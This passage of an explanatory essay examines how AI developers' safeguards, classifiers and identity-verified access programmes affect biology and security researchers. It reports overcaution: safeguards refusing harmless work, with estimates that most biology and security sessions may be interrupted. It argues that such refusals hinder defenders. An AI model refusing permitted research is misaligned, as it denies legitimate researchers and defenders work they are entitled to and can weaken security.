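Filtering and unlearning affect everyone who uses the resulting model, so a vaccine researcher can't regain the missing knowledge by verifying her identity. She can put relevant papers in the prompt, or the developer can keep a second, complete model for approved users. GRAM's removable modules could provide both versions from one training run. The complete version would need the same identity checks that Mythos needs now.

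System-level safeguards can treat users differently, and a developer can correct them without retraining the model. Their main drawback is that they refuse some harmless work. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher for the researchers most affected. If 5% of sessions involved biology or security and the safeguards triggered in 4% of all sessions, they could be interrupting 80% of the biology and security sessions. Even in Fable 5.2, the classifiers block most biology research tasks.

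When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Researchers still get some help, but without the newest model's abilities. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, though this claim rests on the company's own testing. If it is correct, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

Refusals can weaken security as well as inconvenience researchers. Unwire.hk reports that some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The participants reported these numbers themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how severe the flaws were or how many have been repaired. Anthropic says that checking services one at a time can miss flaws that appear only when systems connect, and that minor weaknesses can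 together expose sensitive data. Defenders therefore need help examining combinations of systems and weaknesses, and a safeguard that blocked all such work would block some of the most useful defence.

Verification spares approved researchers many refusals, but those who can't get approval still face them. According to Anthropic's help page, independent researchers can apply for Defense Access. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Blue but not Red. As the table shows, Blue alone doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, so an approved independent researcher usually still gets standard safeguards on both. A further consequence, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), is that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

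The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers also complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. The size of the disadvantage depends on how the best unrestricted model compares with what Blue will still do for its users. AISI found that one leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind, which suggests that attackers don't yet get equal abilities this way. But defenders don't benefit from a stronger model's lead on requests it refuses.

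According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), approved security specialists in Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. This monitoring may be difficult to accept for a firm that tests its clients' systems, because its requests can reveal flaws that the clients haven't yet fixed.
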